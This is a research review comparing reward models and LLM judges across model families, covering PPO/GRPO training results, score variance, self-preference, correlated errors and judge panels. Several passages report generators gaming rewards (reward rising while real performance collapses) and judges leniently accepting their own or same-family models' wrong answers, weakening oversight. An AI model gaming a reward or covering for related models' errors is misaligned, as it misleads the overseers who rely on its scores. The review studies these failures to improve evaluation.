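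*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) argues that developers should evaluate these judges by their effect on the generators trained with them. A score on a fixed set of labelled steps can't show whether a judge suits a particular generator. The paper proposes training the judge to compare good steps with similar but faulty ones, which relies less on precise labels.

Matching a judge to its generator takes a great deal of computation. For each of two labelling models, Zhang and colleagues collected about 1.5 million step labels, each based on 16 completions, or about 24 million completions per model. A developer who adopts a new generator would have to generate new completions. Because training a judge for every generator takes so much computation, Liu and colleagues tested judges on generators they weren't trained for. Hu and colleagues argue instead that most developers want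 to improve one particular model and should train the judge on that model's solutions.

During reinforcement learning, even a matched judge goes out of date because the generator keeps changing. Setlur and colleagues found that their generators overtook both provers within a few updates, yet judges based on those provers still helped. They expected that updating the prover during training would help more, but couldn't run that experiment.

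## Training with a reward model from another lineage

A reward model that scores only finished answers can suit one generator much better than another in training, even though it doesn't have to predict how the generator will continue. Malik and colleagues compared 17 reward models and found that the three best at choosing among a generator's answers gave worse results than most of the others when used to train that generator.

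### How PPO uses the scores

Malik and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method. In each round, the generator answers a batch of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and the program subtracts the KL penalty from each score. A second network, trained alongside the generator, predicts the score. If an answer scores 3 where the network predicted 2, its advantage is +1. PPO makes an answer's tokens more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, but limits how far one update can change a token's probability.

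Two other common methods, RLOO and GRPO, don't use the second network. RLOO subtracts the average score of the other answers to the same prompt from each answer's score. GRPO subtracts the average score of all the answers to the prompt, including the one being scored, then divides the difference by the standard deviation of those scores. In all three methods, the generator learns from differences between the scores of its own answers.

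### A benchmark that predicts selection but not training

RewardBench 2 mostly asks a reward model to pick the one correct answer out of four. Malik and colleagues also had 113 reward models pick the best of 16 answers written by Tulu 3 8B SFT on seven tasks, and the results correlated with the benchmark scores at 0.87. They chose this fairly weak generator because stronger ones wrote so many correct answers that the choice of reward model made less difference.

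They then trained the same generator with 17 of the reward models. Before this training, the generator averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. A version trained on preference pairs without a separate reward model averaged 60.3.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tulu, preference data includes the Tulu set | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
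| Built on Tulu, labels deliberately flipped | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on Tulu, preference data from Skywork only | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The last two columns use different sets of tasks, so scores are comparable only within a column. The reward models built on Llama Instruct came first on the benchmark and in selection, but in training they raised the generator's average by only 0.4 to 2.3 points, compared with 5.4 to 6.6 for the first group. A reward model with flipped labels and a benchmark score of 42.0 did as well as the best of the three.

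Within the first group, the benchmark score hardly mattered. Training with the reward model that scored 49.8 produced a final average of 60.2, and training with the one that scored 68.7 produced 59.8. RewardBench 2 scores could be used to identify very bad reward models but not to rank the decent ones. Other benchmarks had the same limitation. The original RewardBench, for example, gave the Llama-based models its highest scores, between 88 and 90.

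Malik and colleagues also tried weakening the KL penalty from 0.05 to 0.0325, but the gap remained.

### What the comparison isolates

The Llama Instruct and Tulu lineages share a pretrained base and differ only in their later training, so the experiment doesn't test a reward model built on another company's model.

The clearest evidence comes from reward models trained with the same learning rate for one pass through the data. Each number is the generator's average after PPO:

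| Preference data | Reward model built on Tulu 3 8B SFT | Reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu set | 59.5, 60.3 | 56.4 |
| Tulu and Skywork sets | 60.4 | 54.5, 55.8 |
| Skywork set | 58.5 | not tested |

With the same preference data, changing the starting model lowered scores by 3 to 6 points. Leaving out the Tulu set, whose prompts the PPO runs also used, lowered them by 1 to 2 points. The second effect is less certain, because runs with the same listed settings differed by as much as 1.3 points. A reward model trained on the Skywork set for two passes led to a lower average, 57.0.

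Within a lineage, the reward model and the generator could start from somewhat different checkpoints without harming the results. Two of the successful reward models started from Tulu 3 8B RL, which had been through two more stages of training than the generator, and they led to averages of 59.8 and 59.9.

No run used Llama Instruct as the generator. If Llama-based reward models trained that generator well and Tulu-based ones trained it badly, the mismatch in lineage would clearly be the cause. Without those runs, it remains possible that the three Llama-based reward models would train any generator badly.

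### Unfamiliar answers and prompts

One possible explanation is that the reward model misjudges answers unlike those it learned from. Lu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *It Takes Two*, found this problem even when the reward model and the model it judged both came from LLaMA2-7B. They had two generators answer 1,000 questions, asked people which answer in each pair was better, and compared those choices with the reward model's. The paper's headline figure is that people and the reward model disagreed in 35% of cases; guessing would produce 50% disagreement. The same reward model did well on a standard test that used answers from a fixed dataset.

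Removing the questions that caused disagreement improved the trained generator. Finding those questions relied on human judgments, so Lu, Shen and colleagues developed an automatic measure, SEAM. For each question, it takes answers that the reward model is likely to overrate and multiplies the generator's probability of writing each one by the size of the error. An error on an answer the generator would never write has almost no effect on the measure. Filtering the training questions with SEAM improved results by 4.5%.

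*Chasing the Tail* (2025) varied the source of the answers but always built the reward model on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The generator was Qwen3-8B-Base, and GPT-4.1 labelled the preference pairs. The trained generator's win rate was 26.8% when the pairs came from the generator itself and 22.4% when they came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model. The score on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, also fell, from 0.304 to 0.280. Compared with the generator's own pairs alone, using both kinds raised the win rate to 30.7% but barely changed the HealthBench score, at 0.303. The paper suggests that the reward model learned superficial features from Gemini's answers, which the model judging the comparisons favoured.

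Unfamiliarity with the generator's answers can't fully explain why Malik and colleagues' Llama-based reward models trained the generator less effectively than the successful Tulu-based ones. All three Llama-based models were trained on the same prompts and answers as the Tulu-based models, from a Tulu preference set that included the generator's own answers.

The reward model may instead have inherited a preference from its base model. Malik and colleagues had reward models rank answers by eight language models to 977 prompts. Reward models built on the same base model tended to rank that model's answers, or those of its close relatives, higher than other reward models did. The tendency was slight, but it persisted when they separated the reward models by training data. A Llama-based reward model used for selection can only choose among answers Tulu has written, but in training its preference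 could keep pushing Tulu towards Llama's way of writing. Malik and colleagues didn't test whether this caused the poor results.

The choice of prompts also matters, because a reward model that clearly separates the preferred and rejected answers in a dataset may not give useful scores in training. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a training recipe that uses a ready-made Skywork reward model built on Qwen3-8B, considered several sets of prompts. The reward model separated preferred from rejected answers by the widest margin on HelpSteer3, but during training its scores for the generator's own answers to these more complex prompts were inconsistent. The final run used another set.

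### The same ranking can teach at different speeds

A reward model may also rank the generator's answers correctly but give them nearly equal scores. Suppose a generator writes answers A, B and C and almost never writes D. Two reward models both use the full range from 0 to 1 and rank the four answers in the same order:

| Answer | Generator's probability | First reward model | Second reward model | After one step with the first | After one step with the second |
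|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| C | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| D | almost 0 | 0 | 0 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

The last two columns use a simplified training step from *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The step has the same form as the standard guidance formula, here with b = 1. The first reward model's scores for A, B and C are eight times as far apart as the second's, so training with the second takes eight steps to make the change that the first makes in one. The second model uses most of its range to separate D from everything else, which doesn't help a generator that never writes D.

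For a generator that writes only A and D, the order reverses. The first reward model separates those answers by 0.2 and the second by 0.9, so the generator learns 4.5 times as fast from the second. The better reward model for training depends on the generator, even though both always rank the answers correctly.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved a general version of this. They measure the spread by the variance V of the scores over the generator's own answers, averaged over prompts. With other factors fixed, the time needed to raise the generator's average quality by a given amount is at least proportional to

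1 / V^(1/3)

In the example, the second reward model's variance is 64 times smaller for the first generator, which makes the minimum training time four times as long. Actual training may take longer than this minimum. The proof assumes exact gradients and very small updates. For a simplified generator with a separate adjustable number for each answer, the paper also proves that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be far slower than training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly, and that different starting generators can need different reward models.

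Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, with RLOO. They used ArmoRM, a strong public reward model, in place of human preferences, both to label the preference pairs and to measure the quality of the results. They put all the reward models on a common scale, so the differences in variance didn't just reflect different units.

| Reward model | Variance on the generator's answers | Accuracy on the generator's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
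|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the generator's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on other models' answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM with its scores squeezed together | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed version of ArmoRM ranked every pair correctly but improved the generator much more slowly than the less accurate reward models. In the first couple of passes through the prompts, one of the trained reward models even improved the generator's ArmoRM score faster than ArmoRM did. But with longer training, quality levelled off sooner under the less accurate reward models and sometimes fell.

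After one pass, variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the improvement in quality. Accuracy on other models' answers had a correlation of −0.51, though this was negative partly because of the squeezed model. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These figures come from only a handful of reward models.

The table also shows that training a reward model on the generator's own answers doubled the variance of its scores and improved its accuracy on those answers. A mismatched reward model, which scores unfamiliar answers, may therefore make training both less reliable and slower. Malik and colleagues' training results alone can't show how much each problem contributed to the gap they found.

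### What dividing by the standard deviation changes

In the example, GRPO removes the difference in how fast the generator learns from the two reward models. For the first generator, scores average 0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.268 under the first reward model, and 0.925 with a standard deviation of 0.034 under the second. GRPO subtracts the average from each score and divides by the standard deviation, so both reward models give A an advantage of −0.75, B +0.75 and C +2.24.

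Wang and colleagues confirm in their derivation that multiplying all of a reward model's scores by a constant has no effect under GRPO. Under RLOO, a wider spread of scores acts like a higher learning rate. The reward models in their main experiment differed in spread by a factor of up to 1.56.

However, dividing by the standard deviation also enlarges errors. If each score is typically off by 0.05, the first reward model still separates A from B clearly, because their scores differ by 0.40. The second model's error is as large as the real difference between A and B. RLOO would make a small update from the second model's scores, while GRPO would make a full-sized one that may be mostly noise. GRPO also can't correct a wrong ranking or change the relative distances between scores. Razin and colleagues repeated some of their experiments with GRPO and still found that different generators did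 best with different reward models.

### Why selection tolerates what training doesn't

Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores. In the example, both reward models score C highest, so best-of-N selects it whenever the generator writes it, however close the scores are. Razin and colleagues prove that a reward model with a perfect ranking is always optimal for best-of-N. A wrong selection also affects only one answer, while training can build the same error into the generator.

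Conversely, some errors harm selection but help training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified generator in which the push towards an answer is its probability times its advantage (its score minus the average). Suppose the generator writes the best answer 1% of the time, a mediocre answer 30% of the time and bad answers otherwise. If their true scores are 1, 0.8 and −1, the average score across its outputs is −0.44. The push is then 0.01 × 1.44 = 0.014 for the best answer and 0.30 × 1.24 = 0.37 for the mediocre one. Training therefore moves towards the mediocre answer first and can stall there for a long time.

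If a reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer a reward of −1, only the best answer has a positive advantage, and training moves directly towards it. The same error hurts best-of-16, because about 85% of the time none of the 16 samples is the best answer, and the reward model then gives mediocre and bad answers the same score.

A judge can be better at selection and worse at training for reasons unrelated to lineage. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) built its reward models on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and used them with the smaller Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. A standard Bradley-Terry reward model and two variants performed similarly in best-of-N selection, but in PPO training the two variants soon made the generator worse.

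Generative judges can differ in the same way. *R-Align* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with each of two judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, which scored similarly on three benchmarks. The reward rose steadily with both, but the generator's real performance collapsed under RRM-32B. Qwen3-14B belongs to the generator's family, but the two judges also differ in size and training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of family. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compared reward models with 7 to 72 billion parameters and found that a higher RewardBench score didn't reliably produce a better generator. The largest reward model gave the best results, while the smallest encouraged longer answers.

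Shang and colleagues ran a broader test, using 13 reward models to train four generators from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen series. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and how much it improved a generator stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. They then adjusted the accuracy measure to ignore a wrong ranking if all the worse answers scored below the generator's average, since training wouldn't favour those answers anyway. The adjusted measure usually predicted improvement better, but its correlation was still below 0.4.

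Lu, Teehan and colleagues found that judges from other families can be better at selecting answers. These judges aren't necessarily better for training, because training also depends on how far apart their scores are, which answers the generator often writes, and what it writes after each update.

### Reward models built on another company's model

Reward models often do help generators from other companies. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, trained four generators with PPO and tested them on 20 benchmarks. The table gives the change in the average score for four of the reward models:

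| Generator | InternLM2 reward model, 7B | InternLM2 reward model, 20B | Llama-based Skywork, 8B | Gemma-based Skywork, 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM3-8B | +1.33 | +1.60 | +1.43 | +1.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.70 | +0.34 | +1.86 | +2.08 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.00 | +1.20 | +2.09 | +2.89 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −0.20 | +0.76 | +1.59 | +2.15 |

Every generator improved most with the Gemma-based reward model, although none of the generators was a Gemma model. The Llama-based reward model helped Qwen2.5-7B slightly more than it helped the Llama generator. These results make it less likely that Malik and colleagues' reward models failed just because they were based on Llama.

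A shared origin may also help. Both InternLM2 reward models improved the InternLM generator more than any other. With other companies' generators, they trailed the Llama-based reward model by about 1 to 2 points. However, the reward models differ in size and training data, and some of these gaps are small enough to be due to chance.

Dou and colleagues' reward model, POLAR-7B, raised the Llama generator's average by 9 points, even though it started from an InternLM model. It had been trained further to tell different models' outputs apart, and it compared each answer with a reference answer, which the other reward models didn't have. Good training and extra information can evidently outweigh a difference in origin. The versions of POLAR with 1.8 and 7 billion parameters performed similarly on preference tests, but the Llama generator reached 52.7 with the smaller one and 56.3 with the larger,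 so such tests may be a poor guide to how well a reward model works in training.

Wang and colleagues came closer to a controlled comparison. They first trained a generator, built on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, with a Qwen-based reward model that had learned from only 3,000 preference pairs. They then replaced that reward model with a Qwen-based one trained on 20,000 pairs, a Qwen-based one trained on 80,000, or a Llama-based one trained on 20,000. To measure real quality, they used two stronger reward models that they had kept out of training.

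All three replacements improved quality early in training and narrowed the gap between the original reward model's scores and real quality. The Llama-based model narrowed it least. The Qwen-based model trained on the same number of pairs narrowed it more, so the matched base had an advantage, but even the mismatched replacement was better than a matched reward model trained on much less data. Wang and colleagues didn't run the reverse test with a Llama generator, so their results don't rule out that the Llama-based reward model was simply weaker.

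They also found a way to predict some effects of a new reward model before training. The old and new reward models each score about 16 of the generator's answers to each prompt. The method then measures whether a feature, such as length, tends to go with a higher score under the new model than under the old one. If longer answers gain most from the change, the generator should start to write longer ones.

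For the three replacements, the method predicted the direction of all seven changes for which its forecasts agreed across three starting checkpoints. It explained 66% of the changes in formatting and length after 200 training steps. Developers can therefore use it to check a reward model from any company against a particular generator without a full training run. The method is less reliable at predicting quality over long runs. In the main experiment, Wang and colleagues deliberately changed how much reward models valued features such as headings and lists. The method's early ranking of these changes by their effect on the gap between score and quality had reversed by step 200.

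### Values inherited from a reward model's base

Changing the base model can also affect what a reward model favours when there is no correct answer. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026), Christian, Thompson and colleagues studied ten leading reward models built on Llama or Gemma. They had the models score one-word answers to 54 versions of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Llama-based models ranked words about agency, such as "freedom" and "success", relatively higher, while Gemma-based models favoured words about communion, such as "love" and "friends". The pattern reversed for questions about the worst thing.

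Both groups of models favored words about communion over words about agency, but the Gemma-based models did so more strongly. On average, the ten highest-scoring words included five about communion and none about agency for the Gemma-based models, compared with 3.7 about communion and 2.3 about agency for the Llama-based models.

Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the probabilities that the original Llama and Gemma models gave to these words, before training to follow instructions. They then trained new reward models from both bases with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed at first but stopped closing about a third of the way through training. In runs with different amounts of data, it took roughly 100,000 pairs to remove most of the difference between Llama and Gemma. Reward models built on Qwen favoured communion even more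 than Gemma's did, and 100,000 pairs didn't close their gap with either of the others.

More data doesn't always solve the problem. Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models still differed considerably after training on more than 630,000 pairs. The team's training method also preserved each base model's ability to write text, which may have preserved its preferences too.

Christian and colleagues mainly studied one-word answers and didn't use these reward models to train generators. If the preferences carry over to longer answers, a generator trained with one of these reward models could learn them.

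## Do judges from another family catch more errors?

When a judge selects among finished answers, it does the most damage by accepting wrong ones. Developers who want to avoid this often take the judge from a different model family than the generator. The case for doing so rests on two premises:

1. A judge tends to accept wrong answers that resemble the ones it would give itself.
2. Models from the same family tend to make the same mistakes.

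Suppose a generator gets 40 of 100 questions wrong. A related judge would make 30 of the same mistakes, and an unrelated judge would make 20. If each judge accepts all 60 correct answers plus the mistakes it shares, 67% of the accepted answers are correct with the related judge and 75% with the unrelated one. The example assumes the two judges are otherwise equally good, which is seldom true of real pairs.

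### Judges and their own mistakes

Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, collected wrong answers to questions about medical images from six models. Each model then judged all of these answers without being told which model had written them. The analysis adjusted for some judges accepting more answers than others and for some models' mistakes being easier to miss. All six models were still more likely to accept their own wrong answers than other models' wrong answers, with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times as high. A judge that accepts half of other models' wrong answers would therefore accept about 70% to 90% of its own.

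When Jin and colleagues hid a model's wrong answer and had the model solve the problem again, it gave the same answer or a compatible one 79% of the time. Favouritism therefore can't be the whole explanation, because a model that misreads a scan once will usually misread it again as a judge.

This suggests a remedy that doesn't need a second model. Where the model's new answer differed from the one it had accepted, the researchers turned the difference into a narrow question about the image. A fresh session of the same model answered that question without seeing either answer. The check overturned 23.9% of the wrong answers the model had accepted, but also 12.1% of the correct ones.

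Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, asked whether judges also favour other models that resemble them. Plain agreement is a poor measure of resemblance, because two models that are each right 90% of the time agree on at least 81% of questions even if their mistakes are unrelated. Their measure, CAPA, corrects for this:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

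Observed agreement is the probability that the two models choose the same option on a multiple-choice question, averaged over all questions. Chance agreement is what that probability would be if the models kept their accuracies but answered independently and spread their wrong answers evenly. If two models each get 80% of four-option questions right, by chance they would both be right 64% of the time and choose the same wrong option 1.3% of the time, so chance agreement is 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80% of questions, CAPA is 0.42.

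Nine judges marked written answers by 39 models as right or wrong, without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself, even after Goel and colleagues accounted for each model's accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers by Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from its own family, and 67% of those by Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model got more of the multiple-choice versions of the questions right (51% against 41%). These are correlations. Testing the cause directly would be hard because it would require making a model less similar to its judge without changing its ability.

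### Fair and unfair preference

A judge that prefers its own answers may be right, and the preference is unfair only when the other answer is better. If a model writes the better answer 90% of the time, a perfect judge would choose that model's answers 90% of the time.

Even then, the judge may not be favouring itself. If its own answer is wrong, the question is probably hard for it, so its verdict may be close to a guess whoever wrote the answers. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) repeated four earlier studies of self-preference, controlling for this. They measured how much more readily the judge chose its own losing answer than another model's losing answer to the same question. Only about half of the earlier findings remained statistically significant.

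The control can also reverse the order of the judges. These are results for Qwen2.5 models on AlpacaEval, where three other models decided which answer was better:

| Judge | Probability of choosing its own worse answer | Excess over another model's worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| 7B | 37.6% | 4.9 points |
| 14B | 24.9% | 9.2 points |
| 32B | 22.3% | 11.9 points |

The smallest judge chose almost at random, although it looks the most biased in the first column. The largest judge chose the worse answer much less often, and about half of its tendency to do so depended on the answer being its own. An unrelated judge could avoid that half. The rest comes from difficulty with the question, so reducing it requires a more able judge.

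*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges show the same preference for answers from other models in their own family. Judges from four families compared pairs of answers to 194 open-ended prompts, dividing one point between the two answers in each pair. No model judged its own answers.

It might seem enough to check whether a Qwen judge gives more points to Qwen's answers than to the rest. But Qwen wrote the best answers in this test, and the other judges preferred them too. Awuni and colleagues therefore kept the answers fixed and compared the judges:

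| Family that wrote the answers | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from the other three judges | Family preference | Simple measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 points | 5.6 points |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 points | 16.0 points |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 points | 5.7 points |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 points | −0.4 points |

The last column is the judge's support for its own family minus its average support for the others. By that measure, Qwen is heavily biased and Yi isn't biased at all, but their judges raised their own families' scores by the same amount.

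Judges' preference for their own family's answers didn't shrink when the analysis included two human annotators' verdicts as a measure of quality. Familiar wording may account for part of the preference. On average, judges gave each token of their own family's answers about twice the probability they gave tokens from other families, and adjusting for this reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. The adjustment doesn't prove that familiarity causes the preference, since good answers may also be easier to predict.

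The judges also changed their verdict in 55.4% of comparisons when the two answers swapped places. Awuni and colleagues counted these cases as ties, which cancels the effect of position but also hides any family preference in them. Because the prompts had no single right answer, the experiment can't show how many errors a related judge would miss.

### Do models of one family err alike?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested the second premise on two large collections of multiple-choice results. In the collection with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the wrong answers. In the collection with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13%. Some of this agreement would be expected even between unrelated models, because some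 wrong answers are more plausible than others.

In the larger collection, coming from the same company raised the match rate by 6.6 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by 7.6, so the second premise holds on average. Accuracy also matters. In the smaller collection, a one-standard-deviation difference in one model's accuracy changed the match rate by about 5.5 points, while the effect of a shared company was only 2.2 points.

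Kim and colleagues also used the most accurate model from each company as the answer key for other models. These judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from their own company, because they counted a wrong answer as right whenever they had made the same mistake.

Goel and colleagues, using CAPA, also found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those in its group from other developers. Harder questions produced only slightly more similar answers, so question difficulty doesn't explain much of the trend.

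Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had judges choose the better of two answers and calculated the correlation between the judges' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. Leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between three Gemini models from Google. Pairing a leading model with a small open-weight one gave a correlation of only 0.07.

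Three of the most accurate judges, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, come from rival companies, but their average correlation with one another was 0.56. Two Qwen judges that differed only in the random seed used for training were less correlated, at 0.36 to 0.39, though Hossain and colleagues measured this in a separate experiment.

Errors in the benchmark may inflate the figures for strong judges. If 3% of the reference answers were wrong, two judges that each made unrelated mistakes on 5% of the pairs would appear to have an error correlation of 0.33, because both would be marked wrong on the same mislabelled pairs. Because these judges are right 91% to 93% of the time, even a few bad labels would make up a large share of their apparent errors. Still, these results give little reason to expect that a leading model from another company will make different mistakes.

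### Self-, same-family and cross-family judging

In the largest direct comparison, Lu and colleagues tested 37 models on nine benchmarks of logic, mathematics, science and general knowledge. The models judged their own answers, answers from other models in their family and answers from other families. Verifier gain, the improvement in accuracy among accepted answers, was smallest when models judged their own answers and largest when they judged answers from other families.

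The pattern was clearest for strong models. A model that solved more problems was more likely to accept wrong answers from itself or other models in its family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families. Training for reasoning had a similar effect. It raised the Qwen3 models' own accuracy by 35.4 points on average and made them better judges of other families, but they gained less from judging their own answers than they had before the training.

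To test whether resemblance could explain this, Lu and colleagues converted each solution into a list of numbers that represents its content and compared the lists for 12 models. Among the 108 cross-family pairs, the more a generator's solutions resembled the judge's own, the more wrong answers the judge accepted and the lower the verifier gain. The result was the same when they measured resemblance by the probability that the judge gives to the generator's text. Within families, judges also accepted more wrong answers from generators that resembled them more, but the gains were too small to show a clear trend.

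Self-judging gains may also be low because reasoning models often check their work while they solve a problem, which leaves fewer errors for a second check to find. Lu and colleagues searched solutions for phrases such as "wait" and "let me check". They found them in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of those by the DeepSeek models, but in only 1% to 2% of those by Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. This would explain why Qwen3 models gain little from judging themselves.

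The comparison also mixes the effect of family with that of generator strength. When a Qwen3 model judges its own family, the answers come from strong generators, while the other families include the weaker Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. Weaker generators leave more room for improvement, and their mistakes are easier to detect, so part of the cross-family advantage could appear even if judges weren't lenient towards their own family. Jin and colleagues' experiment avoids this problem by comparing judges on the same wrong answers, but it covers only medical images and a model's leniency towards itself.

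Some models labeled as different families also share origins. All the models in Lu and colleagues' DeepSeek family are Qwen models that DeepSeek trained further on its own model's solutions, yet a Qwen2.5 judge paired with one of them counts as cross-family. If shared origins make judges lenient, such pairs would make the cross-family advantage look smaller than it is. The similarity between two models' solutions is probably a better guide to choosing a judge than the models' names.

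These gains are in selecting answers. But when Malik and colleagues used reward models to train a generator with PPO, reward models from another lineage gave worse results than those from the generator's own lineage.

### A different model or a better one?

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared reviews of 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, each with five planted errors. Two reviews by the same model in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of those reviews with one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 raised this to 56.7%.

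Two reviewers overlapped less in the errors they found when they were different models. Of the planted errors found by at least one reviewer, both found 37% to 46%, compared with 52.2% when the reviewers were the same model. But the mixed pair did not find significantly more errors than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so its improvement may come from GPT-5.4's skill as a reviewer rather than the mixture. The reviewers also had different system instructions, and only some of them saw the original request, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of changing the model. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model from another company, did no better than the generator reviewing its own work.

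The same-model records are a weak point in the evidence because they contain no raw model output. Song discarded one run, from a different same-model condition, because its findings might not have been unedited output. The other same-model records remain unverified.

### Panels of judges

One outside judge may miss the same errors as the model it judges, but several judges might catch errors that one misses. If three independent judges are each right 80% of the time, their majority vote is right 89.6% of the time, because all three are right 51.2% of the time and exactly two are right 38.4% of the time. If the three always make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 80% of the time. If they give the same verdict on half of the questions and vote independently on the rest, the majority is right 84.8% of the time.

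A standard formula expresses this loss as an effective number of judges:

effective judges = n / (1 + (n − 1) × c)

Here n is the number of judges and c is the average correlation between their errors. In the last example c is 0.5, so three judges count as 1.5 independent ones. Adding more judges can never raise this number above 1/c.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine judges from seven families. In two of the three tests, the judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, they chose the more plausible explanation for a series of events. An answer counted as correct if most of 100 people had chosen it.

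| Test | Effective judges | Panel accuracy | Best single judge | Shortfall from independent voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 22.0 points |
| SNLI | 2.4 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 14.0 points |
| AlphaNLI | 2.5 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 7.6 points |

On MNLI, even unanimous verdicts were right only 90.9% of the time. Shared difficulty explained just 6.8% of the shortfall there. The comparison with the best single judge is slightly unfair to the panel, because we know which judge is best only after seeing the results. Some of the shared errors may also be reasonable readings, because Kohli deliberately included sentences that people disagreed about.

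A panel gains more from judges with different mistakes, and these may be the weaker ones. Hossain and colleagues compared several panels on the same 400 pairs of answers:

| Panel | Average accuracy of one judge | Error correlation | Effective judges | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
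| GPT, Claude and Grok | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| All six leading models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| All eleven | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

Adding five much weaker judges to the six leading ones raised the majority's accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%. A panel of only the three strongest judges did better still, despite having the fewest effective judges, because a panel's accuracy also depends on how often its members are right. On a second set of answers, about safety, the leading models had a smaller advantage over the others, and the panel of eleven was the most accurate, at 71.3% compared with 68.0% for GPT, Claude and Grok.

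### Reward models that share a base

The same question about shared origins applies to panels of reward models. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five copies of a T5 model that differed only in the random seed. For each of three tasks, they made five reward models from each copy, again with different seeds. All 25 reward models for a task had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test data.

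Reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed more about which of several new outputs was best. In the summarization and dialogue tasks, two such models chose different winners from 16 outputs more than half the time. Reward models that shared a pretraining run also gave one another's winners higher scores than reward models from other runs did. A developer who checks a reward model's choices with another model from the same pretraining run will therefore tend to overestimate their quality.

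Combining five reward models worked better than using one, and worked better still when the five came from different pretraining runs rather than the same one. But even then, generators trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, because every reward model in the group made similar errors. The reward models for each task had all learned from the same training data, and using different pretraining runs can't correct a bias in that data.

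### Weighting the judges

A majority vote treats a poor judge like a good one. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, combined 33 reward models and generative judges in a system called Weaver, which gives more weight to judges it estimates to be more accurate. Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 answers to each question, and each method selected one. These are average accuracies on four benchmarks in mathematics, science and general knowledge:

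| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| First answer, without a judge | 68.4% |
| Most common answer | 72.2% |
| Highest-ranked single reward model | 72.7% |
| Equal average of the ten highest-ranked reward models | 69.1% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| A perfect judge | 91.9% |

Averaging ten good reward models was worse than using the best one, but weighting closed most of the gap to a perfect judge. Weaver infers the judges' accuracies from how often they agree. It needs correct answers for only about 1% of the questions, to estimate how often the generator is right.

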